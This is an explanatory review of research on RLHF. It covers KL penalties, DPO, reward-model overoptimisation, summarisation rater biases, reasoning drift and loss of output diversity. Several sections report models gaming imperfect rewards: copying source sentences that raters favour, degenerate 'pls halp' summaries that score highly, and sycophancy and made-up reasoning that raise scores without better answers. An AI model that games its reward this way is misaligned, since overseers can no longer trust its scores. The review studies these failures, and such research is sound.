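OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports a different kind of damage after PPO training with a KL penalty. The model followed instructions better but did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The paper calls this loss an alignment tax because it gives developers a reason to prefer the model without the training.

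The remedy was to keep training on pretraining text at the same time. The new objective adds a second term, in which t is a passage of ordinary text:

objective = average of R(x,y) + γ × average of log π(t)

The number γ sets how much the ordinary text counts. Adding this text reduced the drops in score on all the tests, and the model scored higher than the original GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raters' preference for its replies hardly changed. Raising β instead worked less well, because the reward fell significantly and scores on the two reading tests never fully recovered.

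A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the replies that the policy writes to the training prompts, so it does not directly limit changes to the model's translations if few prompts ask for one. The penalty can also stay small when the policy stops writing many replies. If a policy kept only a tenth of the reference model's replies, by probability, and never wrote the rest, its KL divergence from the reference model would be just 2.3 nats. Its replies would all be fluent, but it would have lost most of its range. Training on the ordinary text counteracts this, because the policy has to keep giving a high probability to what people wrote.

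### Training on comparisons directly

The formula for the best policy also led to a way of training without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to express the score in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two replies' scores matters. Z(x) is the same for both, so it drops out, and with it the one quantity that nobody can compute. Replacing the scores in the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

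loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(chosen) / ρ(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / ρ(rejected)] )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured as log ratios against the reference model. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the chosen reply's probability and halves the rejected one's, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

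DPO needs no sampling during training, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO weights each comparison by how wrong the policy's current ranking is. When the researchers removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. A KL penalty in PPO applies to whatever the policy currently writes, whereas DPO's loss applies only to the replies in the dataset. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two replies' log ratios. If both replies lose half their probability, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to text that nobody has judged.

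### Looser penalties and moving references

Many recent systems weaken or drop the penalty, partly because it slows training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and add that the penalty may not improve the result. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, removes the penalty because models that learn to reason at length before answering move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so pleasant wording cannot raise the score of a wrong answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

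Dropping the KL penalty is riskier when a reward model or an AI judge gives the scores, because the policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They reason that a small change to a reply rarely makes it much better, so if the score jumps, the reward model is probably wrong there. Their method penalises the policy for settling where the expected reward changes steeply. It beat the KL penalty in comparisons judged by a GPT model, and it stopped a small model from exploiting an AI judge in mathematics. The supporting proof assumes that actions vary continuously, whereas words are discrete, and it does not rule out the policy settling in a broad region where the reward model is consistently wrong. The preference for blunt answers over hedged ones that Fein and colleagues found might create such a region.

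Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with a newer version of the policy. In theory, this gives up much of the protection. If each round of training reached its best policy and the reward model stayed the same, four rounds at β = 1 with a reset after each would produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.25. In the three-reply example, gibberish would rise from 1% to over 99.9%. In practice, training usually stops well short of the best policy, and Ackermann and colleagues found that resets moved the policy into regions where the reward model was more accurate. The danger therefore depends on the number and length of the rounds.

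Standard PPO keeps the policy close to both its starting point and its latest version, but as these two move apart, fewer policies are close to both. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a blend of the two models as the reference, so the starting model always keeps some influence. On 1,000 test prompts about helpfulness, an AI judge preferred the replies of two PPO variants with this change to those of standard PPO 59% and 60% of the time. The variants also earned more reward at the same divergence from the starting model. These win rates reflect fluency together with everything else the judge liked, so they don't show whether the language itself became better or worse.

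Removing the penalty can also make training unstable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end of each attempt had increasing errors as training went on without a KL term. That term compared the policy with its own recent version rather than a pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty keeps language natural.

### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

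The most direct measurements of language come from training that rewards only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained copies of each of three small base models on school mathematics in two ways. Some copies learned from worked solutions by supervised fine-tuning. Others were trained with a version of DAPO's method, which rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model wrote its reasoning. To test how readable the reasoning was, the researchers showed parts of it, without the question, to three other small models and had them guess which answer it led to.

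The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. One of the Llama models confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The Qwen model showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to find new ways to solve a task. The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Copies trained with reinforcement learning that differed only in their random seed had more trouble following one another's reasoning than copies trained on worked solutions did.

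The experiment compared two kinds of training rather than training with and without a KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much a penalty would have helped. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But they define drift as divergence from everything people would write, including wrong answers, so a model that reasoned in perfect English and was almost always right would count as having drifted a long way. They reply that if ordinary-looking reasoning leads to a correct answer on a problem people cannot solve, its meaning must have changed. That doesn't follow if the model has found a better argument and written it clearly.

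Sullivan and Koller cite some practical evidence for a trade-off between performance and natural language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese as it worked. Its developers made the reasoning more readable by penalising language mixing, but the model's performance fell. In ordinary RLHF, raters read the whole reply, so a garbled one usually loses the comparison. But when only the final answer earns a reward, garbled reasoning does not lower the reward as long as the answer is right.

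## Summarisation: what improved and what the raters rewarded

In both the 2019 and 2020 summarisation experiments, raters preferred the trained models' summaries to ones people had written, although the 2019 model had mostly learned to copy from the source text.

### The model that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using 60,000 judgements for each dataset. They told raters that a good summary states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the source. The final test used 1,024 texts from each dataset. Three raters judged the summaries of each text, and the majority decided.

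The trained model beat the human summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. It beat a much simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the source, only 45% of the time on Reddit and 40% on news. The researchers found the reason by comparing its summaries with the sources. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, although nothing in the network's design favoured copying.

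The model copied selectively. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries opened with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post began with a word like "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 had also skipped such openings before the training, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copied sentences.

Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements supported by the source:

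| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The supervised models rephrased the source but often swapped names or merged sentences incorrectly. Ziegler and colleagues describe the output of the models without human feedback as "natural, plausible-looking summaries that are often lies".

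### Accuracy or a quick check?

Copying may have been the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied before the training, and those summaries were accurate, so raters chose them and training made copying more common. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues thought this explanation could not account for raters also preferring the first three sentences of the article to human summaries. They also suggested that raters were quickly checking for copied text, a habit that the online system had made hard to catch.

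The 2020 experiment provides a partial test, because Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their raters much more closely. On news, these raters also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human summary, scoring them 6.23 out of 7 on average against 5.54. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, where the first three sentences outscored the human summary by the most. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Careful raters therefore had good reasons to prefer copied text, so the news result can be explained without assuming that raters were careless.

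Reddit posts are different because they often open with background. In one example, a woman had forgotten to tell one employer about her shifts at another, but her opening lines gave only her age, her boss's age and some facts about the two jobs, and they scored 3 out of 7 as a summary. Copied openings did badly with the 2020 raters, but the 2019 raters preferred the first three sentences to the poster's own summary for 97% of posts. Some of the difference may come from the human summaries, since Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short and low-quality ones. Even so, 97% is hard to explain if the 2019 raters were looking for the point of the post. The need for accuracy probably explains why the model started to copy, and quick checking helps explain why the 2019 raters kept rewarding it on Reddit posts.

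This also limits what the 96% win rate can show. The same pool of workers judged the summaries in training and in the final evaluation. As Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge, such a test shows that the model learned the raters' preferences, but not that the raters judged summaries by what mattered.

### A second attempt with better judgements

Stiennon and colleagues started from about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. They collected 64,832 comparisons, which took raters thousands of hours. They mainly measured how often raters preferred a model's summary to the poster's own.

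Their feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both, but it had also learned to write longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the summaries' relative length and which systems had written them, then calculated the result for equal lengths. This lowered the preference for the feedback-trained models by about five points, leaving the larger one at about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

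The copying seen in 2019 did not return. In summaries from the larger feedback-trained model, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for its supervised counterpart. Better raters may be part of the reason, but the starting model also matters. Stiennon and colleagues started from a supervised model, while the 2019 model that copied started from plain GPT-2. When Ziegler and colleagues applied human feedback to a supervised model, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news.

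The experiment also lacked an important baseline, because the team could not afford to have raters spend as much time writing good example summaries as they had spent comparing summaries. The results therefore showed that human feedback beat supervised learning on the posters' summaries, but not that paying for comparisons was better than paying for written examples.

### Coverage improved most

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary with any unsupported statement could score at most 5 for accuracy, and one that missed an important piece of information scored about 4 for coverage. The feedback-trained models did better than the supervised ones on every scale, and coverage improved most. The larger feedback-trained model scored 7 overall on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the summaries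 written by the posters.

All the models scored highly for coherence, the scale closest to fluency. The ratings for the post about the forgotten work schedule show how little that score could reveal:

| Source of the summary | Coherence | Accuracy | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the post | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Pretrained model | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Supervised model | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
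| Feedback-trained model | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| The poster | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The three models in the table each have 6.7 billion parameters. The pretrained model wrote that she had "royally screwed up" and didn't know what to do, which is clear but gives almost no information. The supervised model wrote that her boss had scheduled her for the wrong week, but she had no shifts at all. The feedback-trained model explained what had happened and lost a point for coherence. Across the models, overall scores correlated closely with coverage. Human feedback mainly taught the model what to include, since its language had little room to improve.

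This skill carried over to news. Without any training on news articles, the larger feedback-trained model averaged 5.25 overall, compared with 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model. A model fine-tuned on news highlights scored 5.4, and its summaries were about 70% longer.

### Why automatic measures missed the improvement

On both datasets in 2019, ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, ranked the supervised model above the model trained only on human feedback. But raters preferred the model trained on feedback for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles.

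Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE on pairs of summaries written by the same model. It agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs from their supervised models, but only about 50% from the feedback-trained one, which is no better than chance. They also used ROUGE as a target, generating up to 2,048 summaries of a post and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked with fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with a reward model. Shuffling a summary's sentences also changes its ROUGE score little, although the result may make much less sense.

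Another possible measure is the log-probability that a supervised model gives a summary. This is close to an automatic test of natural wording, and the KL penalty uses the same quantity. On pairs of summaries from the larger feedback-trained model, it agreed with raters only 47% to 48% of the time, compared with 62% for the reward model. It was higher for the shorter summary about 70% of the time, because every extra token lowers a text's total probability. When both summaries already read naturally, the predictability of their wording is a poor guide to which is better.

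### When a higher score means a worse summary

The reward model also had limits. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on an earlier version of it, weakening the KL penalty to let some move much further from the reference model. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

A little optimisation against the reward model made the summaries better. With more, the raters' preference fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people liked less. Optimising for ROUGE leads to the same problem.

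The paper's appendix shows summaries from a policy 250 nats from the reference model. One describes a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In other summaries, an employee and a landlord also put something off, and the word is again "postponees". The policy used one template for nearly every post. Most of the summaries mention a failed compromise, put three question marks in mid-sentence and end by begging for help, often with "pls halp". The pleas may be an exaggerated form of the "What should I do?" ending.

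These summaries are no longer fluent, since they are full of misspellings and missing words, but a reader can still tell roughly what each post was about. Spread over at most 48 tokens, the divergence of 250 nats is at least 5.2 nats per token, so the policy was typically about 180 times as likely as the reference model to choose each token. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy diverged by only 14 nats, or about 0.3 per token in a full-length summary.

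### The shape of the curve

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons between replies to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

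They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the starting policy writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change, but the replies it keeps come from a different distribution, whose divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score:

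best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero. The number α describes how well optimisation works at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, that gives d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. The gold score there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. At d = 5, or 25 nats, the gain has fallen to zero.

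For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where the gold score is about 1.8. The gain disappears by about 148 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the measured score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. As optimisation raises the measured score, the true score then keeps rising, on average by half as much. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

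### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy started better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with the KL penalty as without it, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak gold score but cannot raise that peak.

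Refitting the reward model on new comparisons might help. In the made-up reinforcement-learning example, a single run to d = 8 goes well past the peak and scores 1.35. Four runs of d = 2, each with a newly trained reward model, would score 1.45 each, or 5.8 in total. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which cannot remain true as the rounds get shorter and shorter.

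The gold model can also be wrong. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and the best of 30,000 was a well-written definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the right answer. Best-of-n can return only what the starting policy might have written, so its mistakes are usually fluent. The curves measure how far one reward model departs from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further problem that the curves leave out, which is that people may choose replies that only appear to do what they want.

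### Later work on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that long-windedness, sycophancy and made-up reasoning combine to raise a model's score without improving its answers.

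Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence allowed, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model treats the quality of each reply as a draw from a bell curve. Each comparison gives information about only two replies, so M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and no method can do better on average than picking the best of those. The best of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, a distance that grows very slowly with N.

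Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score. Log M fitted almost as well, while √M and M fitted far worse. The general trend also held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 12.6, so the rule suggests that allowing much more than 13 nats of divergence risks overoptimisation without offering more gain. That number is only a rough guide for PPO, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

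### Where summaries go wrong now

By 2023, some researchers thought that language models had largely solved summarisation, because people often preferred the models' summaries to human ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested this claim with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The material included very long documents, science news, sets of related articles, video and European law in 24 languages. Three raters judged each set of summaries without knowing who had written them.

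Raters ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while those by GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher for coherence. Four automatic fact-checking methods also favoured the human summaries.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured the models because a single overall preference mixes fluency with content. This cannot fully explain the difference, because their own raters also preferred the human summaries when judging overall. The quality of the human summaries matters too. The 2019 and 2020 models were compared with quick notes by Reddit users and highlights from news sites. When Liu and colleagues commissioned new human summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

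Medical summaries show a similar weakness. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failing of all three models. Giving the models related material from a medical database raised an automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013.

Measuring such errors remains difficult. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had two AI judges check the same 1,000 Bangla summaries for invented content. GPT-5.2 found it in none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 25.5%. A check by five people showed that GPT-5.2 was too lenient, giving high marks even to summaries with small factual errors. On average, the two judges scored coverage lowest.

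Omissions are even harder to detect than invented claims, because the summary contains no false sentence to check. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one included a particular fact and the other left it out. The best existing method they tried gave the incomplete summary a higher omission score than a complete one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

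Their own method changes the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should drop more if the summary includes the fact. This raised the figure to between 76% and 83%, depending on the language model. A simpler version that used one altered fact at a time reached only 59% to 62%, after correcting for the effect of merely rewording the source. Users of the method also have to specify which fact to look for, so it cannot find an omission that nobody suspects.

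## Dialogue: fluency, variety and repetition

A rater can check a summary against its source, but a conversation usually has no such text. Many quite different replies to "hey, what's up?" would be good, and the rater has no reference to show which is best. A reply that reads well alone may also repeat an earlier one or fail to move the conversation forward. But the other person may laugh, write more, get annoyed or leave, and each of these reactions gives some information about the last reply.

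### Learning from how people respond

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such reactions as rewards in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained more than 40 chat models on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them on a website, and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and model replies. They then trained new models on this fixed collection alone and put those on the site too. This method, called offline or batch reinforcement learning, let them test a model before anyone talked to it. The models were recurrent networks with a vocabulary of 20,000 words and were far weaker than today's assistants.

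Most of the rewards came from what users wrote. A program that predicts emojis scored the sentiment of each message and whether the mood improved over the conversation. Three other rewards counted the turns, the words the user typed and the number of times "ha" appeared. Another measured how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message. The last depended only on the bot, which earned half a point for using a question word and half for a question mark. The main models trained on a weighted sum of all seven rewards.

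The algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. Suppose all 20,000 words are really worth zero, but the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 4. Trying the word on someone would soon correct the estimate, but an offline model gets no such feedback, so the error remains and carries into later estimates. Jaques and colleagues countered this with KL control, using a pretrained chat model as the reference.

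Ninety paid workers rated the bots on seven-point scales after at least three turns of conversation:

| Training method | KL control | Quality | Fluency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | No | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Q-learning with cautious estimates | No | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Best of several words sampled from the pretrained model | No | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 |
| Q-learning | Yes | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 |
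| Ψ-learning, which avoids taking the single highest estimate | Yes | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 |
| Ψ-learning, with several pretrained models averaged | Yes | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 |

Fluency improved most. The plain Q-learning bot had learned to ask a question every turn and use all 30 allowed tokens, producing sentences like "where did you say to me?" The bots with KL control wrote recognisable English and became more polite and cheerful. Jaques and colleagues attribute the third bot's diversity score to nearly random output, which suggests the measure can be misleading.

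According to a footnote in the paper, the bots drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but they did not get better ratings for quality. KL control had prevented most of the damage that reinforcement learning would otherwise have done to the language, but the rewards had not improved the conversations.

The researchers also trained a separate bot on each reward, all with KL control. The bot trained on sentiment had the highest quality rating, 2.47. The bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes was rated 2.14 for quality. Its fluency rating of 3.47 was the lowest of the eight, compared with 4.05 for the sentiment bot. Users were told to vote but seldom did. Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals are a more scalable way to learn what people like.

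The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The margins of error on the two quality ratings overlap, and four of the other bots scored below the one trained on votes, including those rewarded for laughter and for making users type more. The bot rewarded for asking questions, which is not user feedback, came second. The experiment does show that votes were too rare to train on, but a service with millions of users might not have that problem. Positive sentiment also measures how users feel, and the supportive phrases that the researchers counted included "you're right", which can please someone who is wrong.

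### Benchmark losses in the first assistants

In 2022, OpenAI reduced InstructGPT's performance losses on public language tests by mixing ordinary text into its training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports that Anthropic's early assistants matched human preferences better as both the policy and the reward model grew. It also lists as a side effect that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. Public language tests rarely reveal this because they usually score one answer per question.

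### Sixteen summaries of the same post

A model can write fluently and still write almost the same thing every time. A user who asks a single question won't notice, but the lack of variety becomes apparent when someone wants ten ideas or a million people ask for a story.

The standard measurements come from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models on the Reddit summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, with and without human feedback, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. One measure counted distinct phrases of one to five words, adjusted for length. The other converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how far apart the summaries were, with a score of 0 for identical summaries. The researchers applied both measures to the 16 summaries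 of a single post, then to a set with one summary from each post.

For their largest OPT models, with 6.7 billion parameters, the averages were:

| Measure | Supervised only | With human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Difference in meaning, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Distinct phrases, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

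The model trained with feedback wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but it still wrote different summaries for different posts. Some smaller models lost a little variety across posts. At 1.3 billion parameters, the difference in meaning between summaries of different posts fell from 0.73 to 0.68. LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters also lost a lot of variety for a single post and a little across posts.

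Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety when they applied the same measures to models that follow general instructions. They suspected that this was because the measures suit short texts better than long answers. They also point out that variety matters less for a summariser than for a chatbot, so their clearest result comes from the task where losing variety does less harm. The summarisers trained with human feedback were less varied than the supervised ones, but GPT-4 judged their summaries better, on both news articles and Reddit posts.

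Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties with β from 0.01 to 1, and stronger penalties gave less variety and generally worse summaries. In theory, stronger penalties should increase variety, because the supervised reference model is more varied and a very large β makes that model the best policy. The explanation probably lies in how PPO trained at those settings rather than in the objective.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

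Human feedback is not the only suspect. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its published training stages, sampling 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. Two versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The Think version learned first from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued on examples from a wider range of sources. The changes in variety of meaning, as a share of the base model's, were:

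| Version | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Models that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% but were much less accurate. Fine-tuning on broader data also restored a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost, which is good evidence that the breadth of the examples matters. The comparisons used for DPO were largely synthetic, so people's taste cannot directly explain that loss.

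*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The variety of its poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. These findings are compatible if a preference stage can remove only the variety left by the previous stage. Karouzos and colleagues explain their own results the same way.

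A model's outputs can become more alike in meaning even while their wording stays varied. On story prompts, the Think model's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the difference in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but someone judging the stories one by one would not see how similar they had become.

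### Elara, and the taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model continued the opening "Without a goodbye," three times. In each continuation, a woman called Elara vanished, her side of the bed was cold, and a man called Liam was left behind. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes the name Elara as a fingerprint of Google's Gemma models and Elias as a fingerprint of other models. Separately developed models can also produce the same words. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked models for words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three model families tested.

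Zhang and colleagues trace part of this sameness to raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as better and truer. If raters choose replies in this way, the reward model's score contains a bonus for typical text:

r(x,y) = true quality + α log ρ(y|x) + noise

Here α is the strength of the taste for familiar text, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives the reply, used as a measure of how typical it is. Putting this score into the formula for the best policy multiplies ρ by a further power of itself:

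π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

If two jokes are equally good but the reference model produces one twice as often, the best policy with no bias toward the familiar also produces it twice as often. With a mild bias of α = 0.5 and with β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, so the policy produces the more familiar joke 2^6, or 64, times as often as the other.

To test for this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply that was more predictable to a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, with a margin of 0.07.

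This is good evidence that the taste for typical replies exists, but weaker evidence of how much variety that taste removes. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole reply, so 0.57 cannot go directly into the exponent. Equally correct replies can also differ in clarity or completeness, and the more typical one may be more helpful. The theory also cannot explain the large losses of variety in supervised fine-tuning, which happen before any comparisons are used.

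Replacing people with AI judges is unlikely to remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge, which suggests that those preferences mostly form during pretraining.

### How much of the loss matters

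A base model's varied output includes a lot of rubbish. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore count only outputs that are both good and different from each other. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it. A program counts as good if it runs without errors, and two programs count as different if they give different results on the same tests.

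Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences had less varied working programs, but wrote so many more of them that they produced more distinct ones overall. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which four run and all four behave differently. A trained model also writes 16, of which 14 run and show seven different behaviours. The trained model's working programs repeat each other more, but they cover seven behaviours rather than four.

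They also did better on creative writing, where an AI judge assessed quality and similarity. That result is weaker evidence, because a judge that favors predictable text may give low scores to the unusual stories that ought to count most. The programming result does not have this problem, although a program that runs is not necessarily useful.

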